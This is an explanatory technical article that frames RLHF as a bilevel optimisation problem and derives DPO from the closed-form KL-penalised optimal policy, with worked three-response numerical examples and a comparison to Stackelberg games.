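# RLHF as a bilevel optimisation problem, and what DPO leaves out of it

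## Reward models, KL-penalised policies and bilevel programs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It was often used for control tasks early on, and became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

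RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert lists it beside supervised fine-tuning, which teaches format and instruction-following, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is left mostly with style and the preferences that people find hard to quantify.

The second step of RLHF fits a reward function to the human comparisons, and the third trains a model to score well on that function. Both steps are optimisation problems. A bilevel program is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem as a constraint, and some recent work formulates RLHF this way.

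### Policies and preference pairs

A prompt x is the text a user supplies, and a response y is the complete text the model returns. A policy π assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses, written π(y|x). The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here the whole response counts as one action. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

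A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. The usual notation is y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. In the standard recipe, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the fine-tuned model generates both responses and human labellers choose between them.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the label as a random binary variable z, which equals 1 when the evaluator prefers the first response, y₁, to the second, y₂. The probability that z equals 1 depends on the prompt and both responses. Two labellers may disagree about the same pair, so a large dataset estimates how often people in the relevant population would pick y₁ over y₂.

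### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives each prompt and response a single real number. To fit one to comparisons, a developer needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which, on a different scale, also underlies chess ratings:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

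Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger gap moves the probability closer to 0 or 1.

Take a single prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are ln 4, ln 3 and 0. Exponentiating them gives 4, 3 and 1, so the choice probabilities are simple fractions:

- a beats b with probability 4/(4 + 3) = 4/7
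- b beats c with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4
- a beats c with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5

"True" means only that these numbers generate the labels. A developer never observes them and sees nothing but the outcomes of comparisons.

Under Bradley–Terry, the probabilities for a over b and b over c determine the probability for a over c. The odds are 4 to 3 for a over b and 3 to 1 for b over c, and their product, 4 to 1, is the odds for a over c. This limits the preferences that a reward can represent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples from a population in which each annotator may have their own implicit reward function. Majorities in such a population can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, even when every individual ranking is consistent, and no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce that cycle.

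Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where the average E runs over the dataset of preference pairs. The loss is the one that statisticians use for classification with two classes, applied to the difference of two scores.

The pair a and c shows what the loss does. Suppose the dataset is large, so that a wins 4/5 of the time, and let d be the gap r(a) − r(c) that a candidate reward model assigns. The average loss on this pair is

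−(4/5) log σ(d) − (1/5) log σ(−d)

and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − 4/5. The derivative is zero exactly when the model's predicted probability equals the observed proportion, that is, at d = ln 4, the true gap. There the loss is about 0.500. A reward model that saw no difference between a and c would have a loss of 0.693, and one that put the gap at 3, predicting that a wins 95 per cent of the time, would have a loss of 0.649. Overconfidence costs nearly as much as indifference. (With a handful of labels that all favour a, the loss has no minimum at all and keeps falling as d grows.)

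The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all three rewards, from (ln 4, ln 3, 0) to (ln 4 + 5, ln 3 + 5, 5), leaves every probability above unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two sets of rewards, and setting the reward of c to zero is a convention. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and note that equivalent functions imply the same preferences.

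### The KL-penalised objective

The policy with the highest expected reward under a reward model always returns the top-scoring response to a given prompt. Developers avoid maximising the learned reward alone because the reward model is only an estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual concern, that a policy trained this way may exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model was trained on comparisons between certain kinds of response, so there is little reason to trust its scores for very different text. Rafailov and colleagues add that avoiding pure reward maximisation also keeps responses varied.

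The remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts its weight on responses that are rare under the reference. The full objective, averaged over prompts, is to maximise

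J(π, r) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change which policy is optimal, because it changes J by the same amount for every policy. The Bradley–Terry loss is also unaffected by such a constant.

In the example, let the reference policy be uniform, with probability 1/3 on each response, and let β = 1. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of (ln 4 + ln 3)/3, about 0.828, with no penalty. A policy that always returns a has a reward of ln 4, about 1.386, and a penalty of ln 3, about 1.099, so it scores 0.288. At this β, always giving the best response is worse than not training. Splitting evenly between a and b scores 0.837, slightly better than the reference. With β = 0.1, always returning a scores 1.276, against 0.828 for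 the reference. None of these three policies is the best at β = 1, and finding the best one takes a closed-form solution.

A real language model has too many possible responses to enumerate. The objective also can't be differentiated in the ordinary way, because generating text involves discrete choices. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards those that scored well. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty accrues token by token.

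All this takes a lot of memory and compute. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be in memory at the same time: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect from an unfinished response. The policy must also generate new text at every training step.

### Programs with a leader and a follower

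A bilevel program has an outer variable u and an inner variable v, each with its own objective. In general form:

minimise F(u, v) over u, subject to v ∈ S(u), where S(u) is the set of v that minimise f(u, v)

The outer problem, or upper level, is to choose u, and the inner problem, or lower level, is to choose v once u is fixed. The constraint on v differs from an ordinary inequality because checking whether a given v satisfies it requires solving an optimisation problem.

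Bilevel optimisation has its origins in economics. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot described two equal firms that each choose how much of the same good to produce. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 version, one firm, the leader, anticipates how the other, the follower, will react and chooses its output accordingly. Salas (2025) solves both versions in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, and a small example shows the difference. Suppose the leader produces q₁, the follower produces q₂, and each unit sold brings a margin of 12 − q₁ − q₂, so more output lowers the price for both firms. The follower's profit is (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₂, which is greatest at q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2.

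| How the outputs come about | q₁ | q₂ | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot: each firm takes the other's output as given | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Stackelberg: the leader anticipates the follower | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Maximising the leader's profit over both outputs | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The last row shows the result of optimising the outer objective over both variables together. This result is unattainable because a profit-maximising follower would respond to the leader's output of 6 by producing 3, not 0. In *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, Pujara and Sinha (2025) distinguish the relaxed feasible set from the true feasible set. The relaxed set contains every pair that meets the ordinary constraints, including (6, 0), while the true set contains only pairs whose second member is a best response to the first. The joint optimum can look better than the bilevel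 one only because joint optimisation allows pairs that the follower would never choose.

The first two rows differ in whether the leader accounts for the follower's reaction. At Cournot's outputs, a leader who treats q₂ = 4 as fixed has no reason to change its output, because the derivative of its profit with respect to q₁ is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0. But the follower cuts output by half a unit for each unit the leader adds, which partly offsets the fall in price. With this reaction included, the derivative at the same point is +2, so the leader can raise its profit by producing more. Salas notes that without the requirement that the leader anticipate the follower's response, the problem becomes an ordinary equilibrium problem with no hierarchy. The bilevel form is useful when the inner solution changes with the outer variable and the outer objective depends on that change.

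According to Pujara and Sinha, nesting often makes the feasible region non-convex and disconnected, and bilevel problems are NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The problem is also ambiguous if the follower has several equally good responses, because the leader's result depends on which one the follower picks. In Salas's example, the leader chooses u to minimise |u| + v, while the follower chooses v between 0 and 1 to minimise −uv. At u = 0, the follower is indifferent between all values of v. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader's best choice is u = 0, with a value of 0. If the follower breaks ties against the leader, the value at u = 0 is 1. The leader can then get arbitrarily close to 0 by choosing a tiny negative u but can never reach it, so the problem has no exact solution.

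In theory, RLHF avoids this problem. In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024), Shen, Yang and Chen propose a reading in which the leader chooses a reward function and the follower responds with the best policy for it. They prove that the best policy is unique when there is a penalty such as the KL term and no limit on which policies the search may consider, so there are no ties to break. The bilevel form also doesn't require two parties. In one of Salas's interpretations, the inner problem is just the leader's model of how something will respond, which suits RLHF because one developer runs both computations.

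### The question that DPO raises

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs with a single classification loss. They derived the loss from a closed-form link between a reward function and its best policy. Developers use DPO because it needs no separate reward model, value model or text generation during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

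In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO implicitly optimises the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. In a special case, Shen and colleagues derive almost the same loss as DPO's from their bilevel program. The one difference is that their outer objective compares responses from the current policy, whereas DPO uses comparisons from a fixed dataset. This leaves open what DPO gives up by never solving an inner problem.

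## When RLHF is a bilevel problem and when it is two problems in sequence

Whether RLHF's policy problem is really nested inside its reward problem depends on what the outer objective measures. Let π_r be the inner optimum, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective J(π, r) for a given reward function r. The formulations in the literature then fit one template:

minimise F(r, π) over r, subject to π = π_r

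Here F measures how badly the reward function r, and perhaps the policy π, fits the human data. The problem is bilevel if changing π while holding r fixed can change F. If F never changes, the policy appears only in the constraint, which excludes no reward function because every r has an inner optimum. A developer can then minimise F over r alone and train one policy on the result. If F does change, the developer must work out which policy a reward function leads to before judging how good that reward function is.

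| Program | Outer objective | Where the policy enters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | Bradley–Terry loss on an existing dataset | Nowhere |
| Sampled comparisons | Bradley–Terry loss on pairs that the policy generates | In how often each pair occurs |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | Bradley–Terry loss on an existing dataset, plus a penalty when the policy would be unlikely to write what people wrote | In the quantity being averaged |

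### Fixed comparisons

Developers of language models usually collect the comparisons before they fit a reward model, an order that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as standard. The dataset D is therefore finished when reward modelling starts, and the outer objective is the Bradley–Terry loss on it:

F(r, π) = L(r)

The policy π does not appear on the right-hand side, so the program splits.

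In the three-response example, suppose D contains a large and equal number of comparisons for each of the three pairs. The loss is smallest at the true rewards, ln 4, ln 3 and 0, where it averages 0.582. The policy is then trained on these rewards. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the inner optimum gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so a, b and c get 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. This policy scores 0.981 on J, compared with 0.837 for an even split between a and b. A developer who prefers β = 0.1 can reuse the reward model, because fitting it involves neither β nor the reference policy. The new policy returns a about 95 per cent of the time.

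Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue for a bilevel approach in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. Their outer objective combines comparisons with demonstrations, which are responses that people wrote themselves. When the weight on demonstrations is zero, they call the two levels "completely decomposable" and identify the pieces as the reward-modelling and reinforcement-learning stages of ordinary RLHF.

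Splitting the problem in two does not determine the reward for b if D contains no comparisons involving b, because the loss is then the same whatever that reward is. The outer problem therefore has many solutions, which lead to very different policies. F does not depend on the policy, so the program gives no basis for choosing among them. In practice, the reward for b will depend on how the reward network generalises from a and c.

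### Comparisons of what the policy produces

Earlier work on RLHF collected comparisons during training instead of starting with a finished dataset. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) ran three processes in parallel. In the first, a policy acted in an environment, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. The second sent pairs of short segments from the policy's trajectories (sequences of observations and actions) to a person for comparison. The third fitted the reward predictor to all the comparisons collected so far, and the first process then used the updated predictor to train the policy.

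In this loop the reward function influences its own training data. A change in the predicted reward changes the policy, which then behaves differently, and so the person sees different segments. To express this in the template, replace the dataset with pairs from the policy:

F(r, π) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))], where y₁ and y₂ come from π(·|x) and a person labels them

The expression inside the average is the same as in L(r), but π now determines how often each pair occurs, so the program no longer splits into two problems that can be solved in sequence.

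Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) present in *PARL* what they believe to be the first bilevel formulation of RLHF. In their general program, a designer chooses reward parameters ν to maximise G(ν, θ*(ν)), where θ*(ν) are the policy parameters that maximise the agent's expected discounted reward under ν. G is the sum of a score for the trajectories the agent generates and an optional regulariser on ν. RLHF is the special case where the score is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of human labels on pairs of those trajectories. The inner problem has no KL penalty, and they consider only cases where its optimum is unique.

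Shen and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) start from a wider class of problems. Their outer variable can change the environment's dynamics as well as the reward, so the class also covers multi-step Stackelberg games. In their RLHF formulation, the current policy generates two segments and the outer loss is again Bradley–Terry. They minimise over the reward and policy parameters together, subject to the policy being optimal for the reward, which settles ties between optimal policies in the leader's favour. The inner problem may include a strongly convex penalty, which rules out ties.

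In *SAIL*, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on PARL, adapt the bilevel program to language models by replacing the two segments with two complete responses to a prompt. Their inner problem is the usual KL-penalised one, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the program from pairs to rankings of K responses sampled from the inner problem's optimal policy, and K = 2 gives SAIL's version.

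| Formulation | What people compare | Penalty in the inner problem | Inner optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Trajectories | None | Assumed to be unique |
| Shen and colleagues | Segments of trajectories | Optional | Unique with the penalty |
| Ding and colleagues | Responses to a prompt | KL from the fine-tuned model | Unique |

The three-response example shows why the KL penalty matters. Without it, the optimal policy for the true rewards always returns a. Both draws are then a, so the labeller has nothing to compare, and the outer loss is ln 2 for every reward function that has a single top response. If a and b have equal rewards at the top, any mixture of the two is optimal, and the comparisons depend on which mixture the solver finds. Near such a tie, a tiny change in the rewards can switch the policy from always returning a to always returning b. With the KL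 penalty and β = 1, raising the reward of b by 0.01 raises its probability by only about 0.002.

PARL's setting is less extreme, because random starting states and transitions can keep trajectories varied even when the policy is deterministic. The ties and jumps are still possible, so the assumption of a unique optimum matters a lot. PARL states that this assumption requires a tabular or softmax policy. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so it can get arbitrarily close to a policy that always takes the best action but can never equal it.

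All of these programs idealise the original loop. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward predictor on every comparison collected so far, including those made under earlier policies, whereas the bilevel program takes all its pairs from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, instead of the KL penalty. Its experiments allow 500 comparisons per run and request new ones every 20,000 environment steps, so most policy updates happen between batches of labels. A scripted teacher provides the labels by picking the segment with the larger true return. For language models, the program also needs someone to judge responses generated during training. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is restrictive and that such judgements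 may be unavailable in practice.

### The case for counting the dependence

Chakraborty and colleagues present their program as correcting an error in standard RLHF, which they take to be the loop of Christiano and colleagues. They write that its reward-fitting step "completely ignores the fact" that the data depend on the policy, which depends on the reward. They conclude that the reward model is trained on an incorrect objective and that the resulting policy falls short of what the designer wanted. In their view, existing methods start the agent off well but don't guarantee that its behaviour won't drift as the data or the environment change.

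Ding and colleagues make the argument in terms of rounds. The dataset at round t contains responses from the optimal policy for the reward r_t, so it depends on r_t, but the loss treats it as fixed. They call the result distribution shift. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps PARL's formulation and repeats the criticism for language models. It attributes standard RLHF's weaker performance at writing positive paragraphs to ignoring the coupling between reward and policy training.

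This fairly describes common practice. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, writes the reward loss as an average over a given dataset, so the loss leaves out the reward's effect on the data. It warns that the reward function keeps changing during training, but treats this as a difficulty for learning the policy.

It is less clear that leaving out this effect is a mistake. Each round of the loop minimises F(r, π) over r with π fixed, then moves π to the new inner optimum. Cournot's firms behave in the same way. A developer who solves the bilevel program instead minimises F(r, π_r), and so accounts for how r affects the pairs, as Stackelberg's leader does. The two approaches can produce different reward functions.

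In the example, with plenty of labels, the loop converges to the true rewards. The loss on each pair is smallest at the true reward gap, so changing how often the pairs occur does not move the minimum, as long as every pair sometimes occurs. The bilevel program behaves differently, as shown in the next table, which gives the average loss of three reward functions at β = 1, excluding draws with two identical responses.

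| Exponentials of the rewards for a, b, c | Inner optimum | Loss, each pair equally often | Loss, pairs from the inner optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 (true) | 0.500, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.582 | 0.625 |
| 4, 0.01, 1 | 0.798, 0.002, 0.200 | 2.178 | 0.528 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The reward function in the middle row is badly wrong about b. It implies that a beats b more than 99 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 57 per cent. On fixed comparisons this error produces a very high loss. On sampled comparisons the same reward function does better than the true one, because the policy it leads to almost never produces b. Nearly every comparison is then between a and c, which is the easiest pair to predict. Lowering the reward of b still further brings the loss closer and closer to 0.500, the least that any reward function could achieve, so the program has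 no exact solution. (If identical draws count, at a loss of ln 2 each, the gap narrows to 0.640 against 0.653 but does not reverse.)

The resulting policy is also poor. Its J under the true rewards is 0.524, well below the untrained reference's 0.828. The leader has lowered its loss by avoiding difficult comparisons, and the outer objective doesn't penalise poor responses.

This problem comes from noise in the labels. The loss on a and b can't fall below 0.683 because people disagree about them, so a leader who can influence the pairs has a reason to avoid those that people are closely split on. With a scripted teacher that always picks the better option, a reward model with large enough reward gaps can predict every pair almost perfectly, so the leader no longer has this reason. Benchmarks labelled that way are unlikely to reveal the problem, though human labels could.

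Comparing the policy's own responses is still useful. If the reward class is too small to fit every pair, or if labels are scarce, the reward model will make some errors, and those errors do less harm on responses the policy rarely gives. Sampling from the current policy concentrates the labels on the responses it gives often, where accuracy matters most. The loop of Christiano and colleagues already does this without anticipating how the next reward will change the policy. Evidence that fresh comparisons help therefore need not be evidence that solving the bilevel program exactly helps, or vice versa.

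Ding and colleagues also claim that their program covers all existing approaches to fine-tuning language models as special cases. RLHF on fixed comparisons is a special case only if the pairs stop depending on r, which removes the dependence that made the program bilevel.

### Demonstrations in the outer objective

Demonstrations give the outer objective another way to depend on the policy. Li and colleagues call their program Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). Written as a minimisation, and for whole responses, its outer objective is

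F(r, π) = L(r) − w E_demo[log π(y|x)]

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on a fixed dataset of comparisons, the second average runs over the demonstrations, and w ≥ 0 reflects the relative size of the two datasets. The inner problem is the KL-penalised one, with the initial policy as the reference. A reward function does well on this objective if it predicts the comparisons and the best policy for it assigns high probability to the demonstrations.

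Both datasets are fixed, so the policy affects only how well the demonstrations score, not which data the developer sees. Chakraborty and colleagues note that in standard stochastic bilevel problems, the outer average runs over data whose distribution does not depend on the inner variable. AIHF is therefore a standard bilevel problem, while PARL and SAIL are not. The leader in AIHF also cannot avoid difficult comparisons.

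To see why the program doesn't split, suppose that people asked to answer the example prompt write a, b and c in the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Keep the uniform reference and β = 1, let w = 1, and compare each pair equally often. (The last column adds the losses before rounding.)

| Exponentials of the rewards for a, b, c | Comparison loss | Demonstration loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 (best for comparisons) | 0.582 | 1.184 | 1.765 |
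| 1, 2, 1 (best for demonstrations) | 0.691 | 1.040 | 1.731 |
| 4, 5, 2 | 0.608 | 1.073 | 1.682 |

The third reward function is best for neither dataset but has the lowest total. A developer who fitted the reward to the comparisons alone would choose the first, which has the highest total. To discover that its total is the highest, the developer would need to know which policy each reward function leads to.

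Ordinary RLHF also uses demonstrations, but earlier, to train the model that later serves as the reference. Li and colleagues show that, for a finite set of responses, the final policy from this sequence is optimal for the sum of two rewards, one implied by the demonstrations and one fitted to the comparisons. In the example, the reference becomes 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. Multiplying by 4, 3 and 1 and rescaling gives a policy of 4/11, 6/11 and 1/11. Response b has a higher probability than either the demonstrations or the comparisons alone would give it, and c has a lower one. The reward function in the last row of the table gives 4/11, 5/11 and 2/11, each of which lies between the probabilities from the two separate fits.

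Li and colleagues argue that the joint approach is more robust because its optimal policy is a weighted average of the policies estimated from each dataset, with weights that depend on the amount of data. If there are many demonstrations and few comparisons, the average relies mainly on the demonstrations, whereas the sum in the sequential approach carries over all the noise in the smaller dataset. The argument assumes that both kinds of data reflect the same reward. But people may write one kind of answer and prefer to read another, for example because good answers take longer to write. Averaging then pulls the policy towards what people write, and a developer who trusts the comparisons more may reasonably prefer to train on them last.

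The demonstration term comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proposed a program with only this term. The outer problem maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, and the inner problem finds the policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Like the KL penalty, the bonus makes the inner optimum unique. (For a uniform reference, the two differ only by a constant.) The reward affects the outer objective only through the policy, so there is no separate reward-fitting problem to solve first.

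Zeng and colleagues also connect their bilevel program to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that looks for the most random policy that matches the expert's average on chosen features. They prove that if the reward is linear in those features, the two programs are duals of each other and the outer problem of the bilevel program is concave. Any stationary point is then a global optimum, which is unusual for a bilevel problem.

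In the three-response example, the demonstration-only program reproduces the demonstrators' proportions. Every policy that gives each response a positive probability is the inner optimum for some reward function, so choosing the best reward amounts to fitting the policy directly, as supervised fine-tuning does. The reward itself becomes useful when actions have later consequences. Zeng and colleagues want an accurate reward so that they can predict the best policy in an environment with different dynamics, where copying the expert's actions could fail.

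Other recent papers use "bilevel" for different nested problems. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places supervised fine-tuning inside preference optimisation. The inner problem adjusts a model's main weights to fit good responses, and the outer problem adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce a modified DPO loss, so neither level learns a separate reward function. *From data to rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward in the outer problem and trains a policy on it in the inner one. Its outer objective is the likelihood of an ordinary dataset, with no human comparisons, so its program is closer to that of Zeng and colleagues than to RLHF.

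## How DPO removes the inner problem

On a fixed dataset of comparisons, RLHF splits into a reward-fitting problem and a policy problem, and only the policy problem needs reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the policy problem has a known closed-form solution. They used it to turn the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy, which a developer can minimise directly.

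### A closed form for the best policy

Fix a prompt x and a reward function r. The inner problem is to maximise J(π, r) over all probability distributions on responses. Rafailov and colleagues call this a "general non-parametric policy class": the probabilities must sum to 1, and nothing else ties one to another. The expected reward and the KL penalty in J are both averages over π, so they combine into one:

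J(π, r) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the weights π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) need not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total turns them into a distribution:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π_r, the objective becomes

J(π, r) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the only optimum of the inner problem, with a score of β log Z(x). Any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π_r.

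In the three-response example, with a uniform reference and β = 1, the weights for a, b and c are 4/3, 1 and 1/3. Their total Z is 8/3, which gives

π_r = (1/2, 3/8, 1/8)

and a score of ln(8/3), about 0.981. Always returning a has a divergence of ln 2 from π_r, so it scores ln 2 less.

For a language model, it is hard to use the formula to get from a reward to a policy, because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens each. DPO instead uses the formula to get from a policy to a reward.

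### From a loss on rewards to a loss on policies

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

For a, b and c the log ratios are ln(3/2), ln(9/8) and ln(3/8), or 0.405, 0.118 and −0.981. Adding log Z (0.981) to each gives back the rewards ln 4, ln 3 and 0.

The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards:

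r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))

Z(x) has cancelled, so the right-hand side contains only the probabilities that two language models assign to two given responses, which take little compute to evaluate. For a and c, the difference is ln(3/2) − ln(3/8) = ln 4, and σ(ln 4) = 4/5, the probability that people prefer a to c.

The last step replaces the unknown π_r with a policy π that the developer can train, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry loss. Write r_π(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) for the implicit reward. Then

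L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(r_π(x, y_w) − r_π(x, y_l))]

where the average runs over the fixed dataset D. This is the reward-modelling loss L(r) with r_π in place of r.

The gradient for a single labelled pair is

−β σ(r_π(x, y_l) − r_π(x, y_w)) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

A training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The factor σ, which scales each pair's gradient, is large when the implicit reward is higher for the loser and small when it is much higher for the winner. Training usually starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero and σ is 1/2 for every pair.

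Let d be the gap between the implicit rewards of a and c. Of the labels comparing the two, four fifths favour a and increase d, each with weight σ(−d). The other fifth favour c and reduce d, each with weight σ(d). The two effects balance at d = ln 4, as they did for the reward model. Without the weights they would never balance, because more labels favour a than c whatever the value of d. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weights and found that it can make a language model degenerate.

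DPO can recover the inner optimum without comparing every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. Suppose people compare only a with b and b with c, and that labels are unlimited. The loss is smallest when π(a)/π(b) = 4/3 and π(b)/π(c) = 3. Since the probabilities sum to 1, they must be (1/2, 3/8, 1/8), which is the inner optimum. If people compare only a with c, minimising the loss gives π(a) = 4π(c) but does not determine the probability of b, just as minimising the reward-modelling loss does not determine the reward of b.

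### Exact solution or relaxed constraint

Researchers describe this substitution in two ways that seem to conflict. Rafailov and colleagues write that the optimal policy for the implicit reward is the policy being trained, so DPO solves the inner problem exactly. Li and colleagues derive a DPO-type loss from their bilevel program by "relaxing the constraint" that the policy must be optimal for the reward. They contrast DPO, which minimises a fixed loss, with their own algorithm, which alternates between updating the policy and the reward.

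Relaxing such a constraint can be a serious mistake, as it is for a Stackelberg leader who plans on an output that the follower would never choose. If DPO relaxed the constraint in this way, it could pair a reward with a policy that is not optimal for that reward.

It can't, because DPO never chooses the two separately. Take any policy π that gives every response a positive probability, and compute the inner optimum for its implicit reward. The weights are

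π_ref(y|x) exp(r_π(x, y)/β) = π(y|x)

Under the implicit reward r_π, the unnormalised weights in the inner solution are the probabilities π(y | x). These already sum to 1, so Z(x) = 1 and the inner optimum is π itself. Every policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, which means that every pair (r_π, π) satisfies the inner constraint. DPO can drop this constraint from the program and still return a solution that satisfies it.

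The substitution also loses no generality in the reward, provided the reference gives every response a positive probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class of equivalent reward functions (those that differ only by a function of the prompt) contains exactly one implicit reward, the member for which Z(x) = 1. For the rewards ln 4, ln 3 and 0, the implicit rewards are 0.405, 0.118 and −0.981.

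DPO does change the set that the developer searches. RLHF searches a reward class R, so its target policies are the inner optima of the rewards in R. DPO searches a policy class Π, so the rewards it considers are the implicit rewards of the policies in Π. If Π consists of exactly the inner optima of the rewards in R, the two methods minimise the same loss over the same set and differ only in how they parameterise it.

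*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a result of this kind for an inner problem with an entropy bonus and no reference policy. If the classes match and both optimisations are exact, RLHF returns the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. In the paper's geometric description, a method like DPO projects the data directly onto Π, while RLHF projects the data onto R and then projects the resulting reward onto Π. RLHF's second projection finds the member of Π with the smallest KL divergence from π_r, because J(π, r) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). When π_r is already in Π, that member is π_r, so going through R does not change the result.

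Matching classes can be quite small. A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. For such policies, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that the policy class contains its target exactly when the reward class does. If the reference is also log-linear, this is because the log ratio of the two policies is another weighted sum of the same features, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

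Suppose the example has a single feature, equal to 1 for a and b and 0 for c. Every reward function in the class then gives a and b the same reward, θ, and every policy gives them the same probability. If each pair is compared equally often, one value of θ must fit both a beating c 80 per cent of the time and b beating c 75 per cent of the time. The best fit predicts 77.5 per cent for both, so θ is about 1.237. The inner optimum gives a and b probability 0.437 each and c probability 0.127. DPO on the matching policy class gives the same probabilities, so the two methods make the same error when neither class contains the truth.

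This argument concerns exact minimisers, which training only approximates. In an experiment on generating positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues gave PPO the true reward function and trained DPO on comparisons. DPO still earned more reward at each level of KL divergence from the reference. An exact solution to PPO's problem would have earned the highest true reward possible at its level of divergence, so PPO's shortfall was a failure of optimisation. Comparing two trained models therefore does not by itself show whether their objectives differ.

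### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

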